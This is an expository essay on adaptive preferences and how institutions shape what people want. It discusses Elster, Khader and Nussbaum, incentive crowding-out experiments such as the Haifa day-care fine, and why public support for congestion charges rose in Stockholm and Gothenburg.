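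*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) takes no stand on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, their being adaptive can't be the reason. Two cases make this plausible. Suppose a woman who grew up with every opportunity tolerates a violent husband out of romantic devotion. Her preference isn't adaptive, but it seems just as bad a reason as Vasanti's for leaving a woman unprotected. The pianist who stopped longing for the stage after her injury did adapt, but nothing seems wrong with her wish to teach.

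Adaptation might still affect how well a preference serves as evidence of what is good for the one who has it. Elster observes that a belief formed by wishful thinking can be true. But if a man would have expected a promotion whatever the facts were, his confidence gives his wife no reason to expect it. Similarly, if the fox would have come to prefer whatever was left to him, the farmer learns little from his preference about whether the grapes would do him good. The farmer can say this without claiming that adaptation makes a preference bad, so she needn't disagree with Dorsey.

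However, people can use adaptation this way only if they think something can be good for a person whether or not she prefers it. On a strict preference-satisfaction view, the fox's preference isn't evidence about what is good for him, because getting what he prefers is what is good for him. Much of the disagreement about whether a preference's history matters is therefore a disagreement about what welfare is.

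Khader's answer to that dispute is part of her definition. According to LibreTexts, she considers a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support such flourishing, and we don't think the person would have formed it in conditions that do. The definition covers some people who deliberately change their desires, whom Elster would exclude. A mother who trains herself to want less food than she needs, so that her sons can eat, could have an adaptive preference in Khader's sense. The pianist would not, if she can flourish without performing. Khader keeps her standard of flourishing vague and basic because people from different cultures agree more about the basics.

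The last part of this definition is hard to apply because it requires guessing what someone would have wanted in a life she hasn't led. Khader herself warns that observers may attribute to psychology what is really due to a lack of options, which is close to Baber's complaint. They may also overlook a trade-off the person is making between different parts of her wellbeing, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. So Khader asks aid workers who suspect that a group has adaptive preferences to first discuss with its members how those preferences affect their flourishing. If the workers still have good reason for suspicion, they and the group look for a strategy for change together.

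### The charge of paternalism

A philosopher who calls someone's preference adaptive seems to claim to know better than that person what is good for them. Critics find this especially objectionable when the preferences belong to poor women in the Global South, and some say Nussbaum fails to respect such women as moral agents. Nussbaum acknowledges that her list of central capabilities conflicts with many preferences women seem to have about their own lives.

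Nussbaum replies that the political goal is capability, not functioning. A government that follows her list might open a women's shelter, but it wouldn't make anyone move in. This answers much of the charge, since women who prefer their present lives can keep them. But if the women in a village would rather the government spent the money on a well, officials who build the shelter have overruled them about what matters most, even though they have forced nobody to use it. Nussbaum also concedes that she uses "choice" in a normative sense, emphasising critical reasoning that many people don't practise.

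Consultation of Khader's kind would let the women explain why they want the well. Perhaps they spend four hours a day carrying water, and the officials didn't know. But if the women still want the well after a full discussion, the officials must decide whether to defer to them. Always deferring would make the diagnosis of adaptation pointless, but the consultation would be a formality if the officials never did.

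Deference isn't neutral either, because if officials provide only what people ask for, those who have learned to expect little will ask for little and get little. Discounting someone's preference when deciding what others owe her is different from overriding her decisions about her own life. Vasanti's willingness to stay may be a reason not to remove her from her home against her will, but it doesn't excuse the police from coming when she calls.

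### Adjusting to a permanent disability

Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs in an accident. At first she wants to walk again more than almost anything. Five years later she has different work and new friends, plays wheelchair basketball, and says she wouldn't exchange this life for her old one. Suppose she means it and would turn down a cure.

By Elster's definition, the climber's preference is adaptive unless she deliberately cultivated it. He thinks industrial workers gained something by acquiring wants they couldn't satisfy, but it is hard to believe she would gain anything by recovering her old longing, since she could never act on it and no one else could act on it for her.

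Bruckner would ask whether she endorses her preference on reflection, and she does. If Dorsey is right, a critic can't fault her preference for being adaptive and would have to show that something is wrong with her life. The same is true under Khader's definition, where a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing. Whether hers does may depend on whether flourishing requires walking or only being able to get around, and disabled people know more about that than most philosophers do.

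Elizabeth Barnes argues that the capability approach would exclude many physically disabled people's preferences as adaptive. If so, the climber's years of experience would make her an expert on life with her disability and give others a reason to distrust what she says about it. A defender of the approach can avoid this by treating her preference as a good guide to how her life is going but a poor guide to what her city owes her. If she has grown content to stay at home because the buses have steps, the city should still buy buses with ramps.

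Her preference also has less bearing on what was good for her before the accident. Her present life may be better for her than life after a cure would be, because she has built it around things she has come to care about. The accident could still have been a misfortune, and climbers still have every reason to guard against one like it.

### Turning down higher education

Suppose a seventeen-year-old has the grades for university, but his parents and friends all left school at sixteen and he wants to repair motorcycles. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education, and argues for clearly distinguishing between adapting the means to wellbeing and adapting its ends. If the boy wants skilled, independent work and thinks an apprenticeship is the way to get it, he may have the same ends as a student and differ only about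 the means. If he once longed to study physics but stopped caring because nobody he knew did such things, he has adapted his ends.

By Elster's simpler test, necessity hasn't shaped the boy's preference, since he could go to university and knows it. But the test may miss the effects of earlier constraints. LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of sixteen-year-olds in the 1970 British Cohort Study who had the capability to continue in full-time education. She found that past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to continue.

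Some of this influence may not be adaptation. If the boy's family needs his wages, he may be making the best of his options, as Baber describes, and a careers adviser who tried to raise his aspirations would be treating a lack of money as a problem with what he wants. An adviser who assumed that a mechanic's life must be worse than a graduate's would be making another of the mistakes Khader warns about.

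Suppose 70 out of 100 well-off pupils with his grades go to university, and 40 out of 100 poorer pupils with the same grades do. If the poorer pupils had gone at the same rate, 30 more of them would have gone. But the figures don't show which 30 of the 60 who declined would have gone, or whether this boy is one of them. The richer pupils' rate isn't obviously the right standard either, since some of them may go only because everyone around them went. Burchardt is right to treat such a systematic pattern as a sign of injustice, and it gives a government reason to look for the causes, but not to tell any particular boy that he is wrong about what he wants.

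Elster suggests letting people learn about alternatives without committing themselves. The boy could spend a term at university while the workshop kept his apprenticeship open. Elster worries that people who kept sampling different ways of life would end up better informed but with less character, though one term seems unlikely to do that. If the boy goes back to the workshop afterwards, it will be much harder to argue that his preference should count for less.

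## How institutions change what people want

The fox stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them, but institutions also change what people want without putting anything out of reach. People may come to value different things when they start a new job, change schools or get paid for something they used to do for free. Bowles describes five channels through which markets and other economic institutions affect preferences. He finds most of them plausible, but warns that few are backed by enough evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic.

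### Five channels

An institution can affect people's choices by changing what kind of situation they think they are in. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject it. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues chose some proposers because they did well in a trivia quiz, and described the game to them as an exchange. They picked other proposers at random and told them to divide $10. The quiz winners offered significantly less in both games, although both groups of proposers had the same options.

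This framing effect does not depend on the feasible set, and it may not involve a lasting change in preferences. Bowles thinks market-like situations bring out selfish responses people already had, and he knows of no evidence that people keep making the same choices once the framing is gone. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, argue that long exposure can change people more deeply. They imagine Fred, whose honesty depends on the cues around him. If he works for years at a bank where colleagues see little wrong with deceiving clients, more and more situations will prompt him to be dishonest.

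Payment can also interfere with the motives people already have. The economist Thomas Schelling worked at the White House in the early 1950s, when staff willingly came in on Saturdays. He recalled that Saturday meetings virtually disappeared after the President ordered overtime pay for them (Bowles and Polanía Reyes, 2009, *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*). Bowles attributes such effects to a desire to feel competent and self-determining. In many experiments, people who did something for an explicit reward came to like it less, even when the reward was only symbolic. Close supervision and deadlines seem to have the same effect.

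Blood donation is the classic example. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective donors in Kansas City and Denver and found that offering money made people with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to donate. In a later Swedish experiment, payment reduced the share of women willing to become donors from 52% to 30% but had no effect on men. The reduction disappeared when the women could give the money to charity, which suggests that they disliked appearing to donate for money rather than that they cared less about giving blood.

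Payment changes the feasible set by letting people give blood for money. Adaptation would make people like an option more once it became available, but these donors turned away from it.

Institutions also reward some ways of treating other people more than others. Bowles cites Ammar Siamwalla's study of markets in Thailand, where rice buyers can check the quality of the rice on the spot, so they can deal with strangers. Nobody can tell the quality of raw rubber at the point of sale, so rubber buyers rely on sellers they trust. A reputation for honesty is therefore worth more to a rubber seller than to a rice seller.

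Bowles has a simple model of how such traits spread. People copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. If *p* is the share of people who are honest, it stops changing when these two influences cancel out:

ασ(*p* − *k*) / (1 − α) = *b*(cheat) − *b*(honest).

Here *b* is the average payoff to each type, α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs, σ is the strength of the conformist pull, and *k* is the share at which conformity favours neither type. Suppose that α and *k* are both 0.5 and σ is 1, so the left side is *p* − 0.5. Suppose also that cheats earn 2*p* − 1.2 more than honest people, a gap that grows with *p* because cheats have more honest people to exploit. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.7, so seven in ten people stay honest even though cheats earn 0.2 more.

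If a more anonymous market then makes it easier for cheats to escape their reputations, their advantage might rise to 2*p* − 1.1, and the honest share would fall to 0.6. The market changes which traits succeed, and therefore which ones people copy, so this can happen without anyone losing an option.

People's daily tasks can affect their preferences too. Melvin Kohn and his collaborators found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in their children. Independent men may choose independent jobs, so Kohn's group used data collected over time to estimate the influence in each direction. They found that jobs did affect personality. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their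 leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both.

Some of this could be adaptation, since a clerk who is never allowed to decide anything at work may stop wanting to. But her job doesn't prevent her from joining a club or going to political meetings, so adaptation doesn't directly explain why she would lose interest in them. Kohn's explanation is that people apply what they learn at work to the rest of their lives. But Karasek's evidence is about what workers did, not what they wanted, and a clerk who stays at home may have lost confidence rather than interest.

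Finally, institutions influence who teaches children and what they teach. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that a society's economy predicted whether adults trained children mainly to comply or to assert themselves. In industrial societies, schools do much of this training. Bowles describes two American studies in which supervisors gave higher ratings to workers whose peers considered them dependable and punctual, and lower ratings to those considered creative and independent. High school teachers rewarded the same traits with better grades, even among students with equal test scores.

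Bowles cautions that nobody knew whether schools produced the traits they rewarded. If they do, the result need not be adaptation, which means giving up a desire because it can't be satisfied. A woman who learned obedience as a small child may never have wanted independence.

### A fine that made parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine. The other four centres never charged one.

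| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. One is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. The parents' contracts said nothing about lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would expel a child if they were late too often. A centre that responded with a small fine seemed unlikely to do anything worse. If being late was worth more than 10 shekels to a parent, she could now be late as often as she liked. When the centre dropped the fine, she had no reason to think it had become stricter.

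The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine made it look like a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

On the information account, parents changed their beliefs and behaviour but not their preferences. The other account is harder to classify. A parent might always have ranked buying an extra half-hour above hurrying, and hurrying above taking advantage of a kind teacher. In that case the fine changed which of these she thought she was doing, but not her ranking. Bowles would still call this a change in preferences, because he counts how people interpret a situation as part of their preferences.

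Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. In their preliminary analysis, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine, and rose further when the fine ended. It rose most among families who had already been late most often.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey and got the opposite result to the Haifa study. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and would go back to their old behaviour when it ended. They also found very little evidence that fines weakened social motives. Because respondents only imagined the fine, the survey doesn't show that the Haifa results were wrong, but it is a reason not to expect parents elsewhere to react the same way.

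### Predicting behaviour when a policy changes preferences

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under the old one, because the new policy may change what people expect. Bowles and Polanía Reyes extend this "Lucas critique" from beliefs to preferences. Suppose an official measures how public-spirited people are and uses the result to design a fine or bonus that will make them contribute more. Her prediction of its effect will be wrong if the fine or bonus changes how public-spirited they are.

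Economists usually assume that incentives don't change how people's values affect their behavior, so they add the two effects together. Bowles and Polanía Reyes call this assumption separability. Incentives crowd out social motives when the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and crowd them in when it is larger.

Bowles and Polanía Reyes illustrate crowding out with an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala on 192 German students. Each student chose how much effort, from 0 to 120, to put into a team project that benefited all its members. Some teams paid a bonus to whoever contributed most.

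| Bonus | Effort if students were purely selfish | Effort predicted under separability | Actual average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

Suppose a manager wants her students to contribute an average effort of 62. Without a bonus, they contribute 12 more than selfish students would. She calculates that selfish students would contribute 50 with a bonus of 60, so she adds 12 and expects to reach her target. Instead, the average is 53, because with the bonus her students contribute only about 3 more than selfish students would.

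To estimate the effect of other bonuses, Bowles and Polanía Reyes fit a straight line to the results for the two bonuses. For a bonus close to zero, the line gives an effort of 34.6, which is less than students contributed with no bonus. The manager would need a bonus of about 89 to raise effort to 62, and any bonus below 8 would produce less effort than none. These figures are rough, since a straight line fits any two points and the small bonus had no statistically significant effect on effort.

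The large bonus did make students work harder. Bowles and Polanía Reyes point out that researchers often take such an increase as evidence against crowding out, when they should compare it with the increase they would have seen if social motives had stayed the same. For the same reason, an official who discovers crowding out shouldn't necessarily abandon incentives, since she may need larger ones to make up for the lost goodwill.

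The experiment doesn't show that the students' preferences changed in any lasting way. They may just have treated the project as a contest while there was a prize. Josef Falkinger and colleagues have better evidence of a lasting change. They found that after an incentive scheme ended, people who had experienced it contributed 26% less to a common project than people who never had. But Bowles and Polanía Reyes doubt that much can be learned from experiments lasting a few hours about how preferences form, a process they compare to acquiring an accent.

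Officials also can't assume that people in different places will respond alike. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* describes attempts to pay people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Modest payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, but a randomised trial in the United States found that such payments had negative effects on people hesitant about the vaccine.

### When incentives strengthen social motives

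Bowles and Polanía Reyes reviewed 51 experimental studies and found crowding out in many of them, but also some cases of crowding in. At Hokkaido University, for example, students cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, although their own incentives hadn't changed. They seem to have already wanted to cooperate, provided nobody took advantage of them. If so, the punishment changed their beliefs about other people but not their preferences.

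Bowles and Polanía Reyes see both effects in an experiment that Juan Camilo Cardenas ran with rural Colombians. Each participant decided how many units, up to 8, to take from a shared resource resembling a forest. They took 4.5 on average with no fine, 2.7 with a low fine and 2.3 with a fine more than three times as high. The low fine reduced what people took by about as much as separability predicts, but raising it had almost no further effect. Because the size of the fine seemed to matter so little, Bowles and Polanía Reyes infer that people responded mainly to the presence of a fine, which had strengthened their social motives. Cardenas thinks the fine alerted people to their shared interest in the forest. However, the experimenters also announced how much it would be best for everyone to take, so the announcement may have been responsible.

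In 2002 Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by 94%. Selfish shoppers would also use fewer bags if they had to pay for them, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the tax strengthened social motives. But Bowles and Polanía Reyes think it did, because a publicity campaign had explained the purpose of the tax and other people could see who was still using the bags. The Haifa centres didn't explain their fine to parents, and other parents didn't necessarily know who was late.

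An incentive's effect also depends on what people think it reveals about whoever imposes it. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had investors send money to trustees, who could send some of the proceeds back. Each investor asked for a particular amount and could threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. When investors asked for a modest share, the threat reduced what they got back by a statistically insignificant 8%. When they asked for most of the gains, the reduction was 38%. The third of investors who chose not to threaten a fine earned 50% more than those who did.

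### Living under an institution for years

Bowles ended his 1998 review by calling on researchers to run the same economic experiments in very different societies, and he then did so with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others. They ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were larger in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together.

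This differs from what Bowles's model of honest people and cheats would suggest if markets made life more anonymous. Bowles and Polanía Reyes propose that people who often gain from trading with strangers learn to be generous to them. The two ideas are compatible because the model describes idealised markets where nobody's reputation matters, and many real markets are more like the Thai rubber trade.

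But the games don't show that markets made anyone generous. Nobody assigned these societies to their ways of life at random, and generous people may find it easier to trade. People also make larger offers if they expect others to reject small ones, so some of the differences in offers may come from beliefs rather than preferences.

In a later round of games across fifteen populations, Henrich and colleagues added an onlooker to the dictator game who could pay to fine the player dividing the money. People gave significantly more than in the ordinary dictator game in only two populations, and significantly less in four. Workers in Accra, Ghana, gave 30% less. Christians and Muslims had given 23% more than people outside the world religions in the ordinary game, but this difference almost vanished with an onlooker. Since the same people played both games, this looks more like a response to the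 situation than a lasting change in what they cared about.

The division of Germany is better evidence of lasting change, because most Germans did not choose which system they lived under from 1945 to 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should provide for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for economic circumstances. The gap was larger among older people, and older East Germans had lived under communism for longer. It was shrinking, and the researchers estimated it would take one to two generations to close.

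It is reasonable to think some preferences changed here, but the surveys can't fully separate preferences from beliefs. Someone who thinks people lose their jobs through bad luck may want more generous benefits than someone who blames laziness, even if both care equally about the unemployed. Millions of people also left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so those who stayed may have been more sympathetic to a large state to begin with.

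The slow convergence in East Germany looks more like habit, or like what people learn while growing up, than like adaptation in Elster's sense. If East Germans had stopped wanting private alternatives only because the state didn't allow them, the desire should have returned soon after 1990.

Researchers in India separated tastes from beliefs more directly. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women, and officials in West Bengal chose the villages at random. Beaman and colleagues, in *Powerful Women* (2009), played villagers a recording of a leader's speech, read by a man for some listeners and by a woman for others. In villages that had never had a reserved leadership, men rated the leader as less effective when the voice was a woman's, but this bias disappeared in villages that had had one. After ten years of the policy, women were also more likely to stand for and win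 unreserved seats in villages where the leadership had repeatedly been reserved for a woman.

Yet villagers who had lived under a woman leader still said they preferred male leaders about as much as other villagers did, even though their beliefs and behaviour had changed. Hoff and Stiglitz likewise discuss the reserved seats under perception and cognition rather than preferences. If the villagers had adapted to losing the option of a male leader, as the fox did to grapes it could not reach, they should have come to want one less.

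## When a reform creates its own support

Gothenburg's politicians took the idea of a road charge from Stockholm, where public opinion had changed even more. Few people there had asked for a charge. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls. But her party then needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return.

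From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. The trial then ended, and in a referendum that September 53% of valid votes were for keeping the charge. It returned permanently in August 2007. Eliasson compares six surveys in which researchers asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on it:

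| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2010 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Researchers asked nearly the same question each time, but they sampled the whole county up to 2006, the city in 2007 and 2010, and the county's urban core in 2011. Support was usually about three points higher in the city than in the county, so perhaps a quarter of the 12-point rise between 2006 and 2007 comes from the change of area.

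The wording of the 2011 question is also uncertain. Eliasson reports that it was the usual one, but Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability*, write that people in Stockholm said how they would vote on abolishing the charge, while people in Helsinki and Lyon did so for introducing one. A question about abolition may remind people of what they stand to lose. But support had already reached 65% in 2007, so the wording in 2011 can't explain much of the rise.

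### Why support might rise

Residents may have come to support the charge because they learned what it does. Their preferences may have adapted, in Elster's sense, because the charge changed what they could have. They may favour whatever policy is already in place, or the charge's opponents may have given up.

Most commentators thought that residents had underestimated how much traffic the charge would remove and changed their minds when they saw the results. Eliasson finds little evidence for this in what people said about the charge's effects. More of them saw benefits once the trial began, but the increase seems too small to explain a 19-point jump in support. Between 2006 and 2007, beliefs about the effects stayed the same while support kept rising. By 2010, those beliefs had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, but support had not fallen with them.

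Support also more than tripled from its lowest level among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers sampled different people each time. Eliasson suggests that after a few years few residents could remember what traffic had been like before. Suppose a woman came to support the charge in 2006 because the queues got shorter, but by 2011 had forgotten the earlier queues. She would then count as a supporter who sees no effect, even though she came to support the charge because she saw its effect.

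People may also have learned more about their own lives than about the traffic. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) concludes that personal experience gave people a new understanding of what the charge meant for their own well-being. A driver who had dreaded rearranging her week might hardly notice the difference. Private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30%, but the changes that people reported making added up to only 5–10% when Eliasson totalled them.

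Stockholm carried out the test that the bus commuter needed by lifting the toll. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that traffic stayed 5–10% below its 2005 level in the year without it, although roadworks made the counts less reliable. Some drivers evidently kept their new habits even when driving was free again. They may have found that they preferred the alternative, or bought a motorcycle during the trial and not wanted to sell it.

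Elster's mechanism could have worked in two ways. First, residents may have stopped wanting clear roads because they never expected to have them, then wanted them again once the charge made them possible. But people in cities without a charge don't seem to have accepted congestion. In 2011, 55% of respondents in Helsinki and 62% in Lyon agreed that congestion was one of their city's largest problems. Those who agreed were more likely to want extra road capacity, but no more likely to want a charge.

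The other possibility is that residents stopped wanting free driving once they couldn't have it. Hamilton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schade and Baum found that people were more favourable to a road charge if they believed it was certain to be introduced. Nobody had lived with the charge, so they can't have learned about it from experience, and it wasn't yet the status quo. This is better evidence for adaptation than anything in the Stockholm surveys, though some participants may just have stopped objecting.

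Adaptation is a poor explanation for why support for Stockholm's 2006 congestion charge trial rose from 34% to 53%. The trial had an end date and a referendum to follow, so residents had good reason to think they could have free roads back. It is also unlikely that opponents had already given up, since they could still win the vote.

Opponents of the congestion charge had less to fight for later. By 2007 every political party in Stockholm supported it, according to *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017), and the share of residents who would "certainly" vote no had dropped from 35% to 16%. Resignation can raise the usual measure of support without converting anyone, because that measure leaves out the undecided. If half of the opponents in 2005 had switched to "don't know" and nobody else had moved, measured support would have risen from 34% to about 50%. But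 the share of all respondents answering yes also rose, from 30% in 2005 to 52% in 2007, so resignation is at most part of the explanation.

The charge had also changed by then. Politicians had agreed on a ten-year package of transport projects worth about €10 billion, and had set aside the charge's revenue for a motorway bypass. Eliasson thinks this signalled to motorists that driving was acceptable, and helped turn a moral quarrel into a technical question. If he is right, some residents who said yes in 2007 were approving a different policy from the one they had rejected in 2005.

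A preference for whatever exists could explain both the early rise and the later one. Eliasson suggests it might come from loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than we would value gaining it. Suppose a driver would have to pay a €2 charge to cross the boundary, but would save ten minutes. Before the charge is introduced, the ten minutes are a possible gain, which she values at €1.50, so she votes no. Once the charge is in place, abolishing it would mean losing the same ten minutes, which she now values at €2.50, so she votes to keep it.

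A poll from August 2009 fits this explanation. Pollsters asked whether the charge should go up, go down or stay the same, and 56% wanted no change, 26% wanted it lower and 18% wanted it higher. Börjesson and colleagues interpret this as 74% support for the charge. That probably overstates support, since anyone who wanted to abolish the charge could only ask for it to be lower.

### Telling the explanations apart

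Researchers can't find out why people changed their minds just by asking them afterwards. In 2006, 29% of Stockholm respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In 2007, only 13% remembered having become more positive in 2006.

A better study would question the same people before and after a reform and record their beliefs about it as well as their votes. If people are learning, most of those who come to support the charge should have formed a more favourable view of its effects, and a trustworthy forecast should persuade some of them before the reform. If they favour whatever is already in place, support should also grow among people who learned nothing new. Someone who has just moved from a city with free roads should then like the charge less than a neighbour who knows just as much about it but has lived with it for years.

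Adaptation and resignation are harder to separate, because both should weaken if the city announces a binding vote on repeal. A researcher could try to tell them apart by asking residents privately, before any announcement, whether they would choose free roads if the decision were theirs alone. An opponent who had given up would still choose free roads, but one who had adapted would not.

### Hess and Börjesson's test in four cities

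Hess and Börjesson could not track how individuals changed, because the two Gothenburg surveys used different people. Instead, they examined which part of the link between attitudes and votes had changed. They used data from 1,837 people in Stockholm, 1,178 in Helsinki, 1,500 in Lyon and 3,111 in Gothenburg.

Respondents had rated statements such as "taxes are too high" and "motor traffic is a large threat to nature". From these ratings Hess and Börjesson estimated each person's attitudes to the environment, taxation, equality and the use of prices to share out scarce things. They combined the four attitudes with how often the person paid the charge, or expected to:

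score = *a*₁(environment) + *a*₂(taxation) + *a*₃(equality) + *a*₄(pricing) + *c*(toll trips).

The weights *a* and *c* measure how strongly each factor affects the vote, and *c* is negative because frequent payers are less favourable. Four thresholds divide the scale into the five possible answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". The model allows for chance, so a higher score makes a favourable answer more likely without guaranteeing it.

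In this model, support can rise because people's attitudes change or because they pay the charge less often than they expected. It can also rise because an attitude has more influence on support, as concern for the environment would if environmentalists came to see the charge as a green policy. Finally, the thresholds can fall, so that people with the same score give more favourable answers.

In Gothenburg, people's broader attitudes had barely moved. Hess and Börjesson found that a model with the same weights and thresholds in both years fitted the answers badly. They then let the thresholds and a few effects of gender and car ownership on attitudes differ between years. Letting everything else differ as well did not significantly improve the fit. All four thresholds had fallen. By their estimates, someone with a score of zero had a 29% chance of answering yes in 2012 and a 43% chance in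 2013.

The comparison between cities points the same way. In all four cities, people with greener attitudes and people less hostile to taxes were more favourable to a charge, while those who paid or expected to pay often were less favourable. Lyon was a partial exception, because attitudes to pricing made no difference there. Yet in 2011 support was 68% in Stockholm, 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon. Hamilton and colleagues estimated what support would have been if respondents in all three cities had owned the same number of cars, paid the same tolls and held the same attitudes. It would still have been 48% in Stockholm, against 27% in Helsinki and 20% in Lyon.

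Since neither attitudes nor self-interest could account for the difference, Hess and Börjesson concluded that people had accepted the status quo. This argument by elimination rules out only the explanations they measured. A lower threshold means that people with the same attitudes, paying the same tolls, became more favourable for some other reason. They may have accepted the status quo, but they may also have found the charge less trouble than they had feared, or given up opposing it.

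*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) used the Gothenburg surveys to estimate how much of the change in attitudes came from benefits and costs that differed from what people expected, from the use of the revenue and from new ways of seeing the charge. It found that the main cause was a bias towards the status quo. Some of the other factors contributed a little, but none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) reports that attitudes improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who travelled as before and paid the charge.

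Status quo acceptance is therefore the best-supported explanation for Gothenburg. The case is weaker for Stockholm, where the parties, the newspapers and the use of the revenue all changed at about the same time as public opinion.

### Charges that stayed unpopular

People don't always come to accept a charge. In 1997 Lyon opened a new section of its ring road. A private company had paid part of the cost and was entitled to recover its investment through tolls. The authorities rearranged parallel roads to steer traffic onto the new one, so that enough drivers would pay. Residents organised a boycott, demonstrated weekly at the toll barriers and destroyed some of them. Hess and Börjesson describe the charge as abolished, but Hamilton and colleagues say the authorities cancelled the company's contract, took over the road and drastically cut the toll.

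Lyon's drivers lost their free alternatives and wanted them back, which made things difficult for the authorities. This suggests that taking an option away is not enough to make people stop wanting it.

The case is also a reason for caution about the cities where support did rise, which include London, Milan, Singapore and several in Norway. A charge that stays unpopular may be abolished before researchers can measure a slow increase in support. Voters in Edinburgh rejected a charge in 2005 before it began, so nobody knows whether they would have come to like it. New York's early attempt also failed, and drivers there have paid a charge only since January 2025.

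Gothenburg is a less clear success than its two surveys suggest. In September 2014, ten months after the survey that found 50% in favour, 57% voted against the charge in a city referendum. Only about four in ten people had returned the survey, so it may have missed many opponents, or opinion may have changed before the vote. Politicians kept the charge anyway and raised it at peak times four months later.

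Support declined in Gothenburg after that increase, and in Stockholm after a larger one in 2016. Börjesson suggests several reasons, including that people lost trust, that the increases had little effect on traffic, and that the revenue was spent on railways that were poor value for money. By 2017 people had lived with the higher charges for only a year or two, so they might have got used to them later. But evidently people don't accept every change as soon as a city makes it.

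### A model with two regimes

Suppose a resident can live under regime A, with free roads, or regime B, with a road charge. Her unadapted value for a regime is how much she would value it if she were used to neither. Let this be 5 for A and 6 for B, and suppose she values whichever regime is in force by 2 more because she is used to it. The table shows her values in this case and in a second case where her unadapted value for B is 4.

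| Unadapted value of B | Regime in force | Her value for A | Her value for B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 7 | 6 | A |
| 6 | B | 5 | 8 | B |
| 4 | A | 7 | 4 | A |
| 4 | B | 5 | 6 | B |

In both cases she opposes the charge before it exists and defends it afterwards. But by her unadapted values, the charge is an improvement in the first case and a mistake in the second. So we can't tell from her earlier opposition or her later support whether the reform was an improvement.

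More generally, let *d* be B's unadapted value minus A's, and let *h* be the bonus a regime gets for being in force. She prefers A while living under A if *d* is less than *h*, and she prefers B while living under B if *d* is greater than −*h*. If she does both, an observer learns only that *d* is between −*h* and *h* (−2 and 2 in this example), meaning that neither regime is better by more than the bonus.

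She reveals more when she votes against what she is used to. If she wants the charge while the roads are still free, B must be better by more than 2 to overcome A's bonus. If she still wants free roads after living with the charge, A must be better by more than 2. So on this model, the 57% who voted against Gothenburg's charge after paying it for twenty months are better evidence about its merits than the same share of opponents would have been in 2012, before it began.

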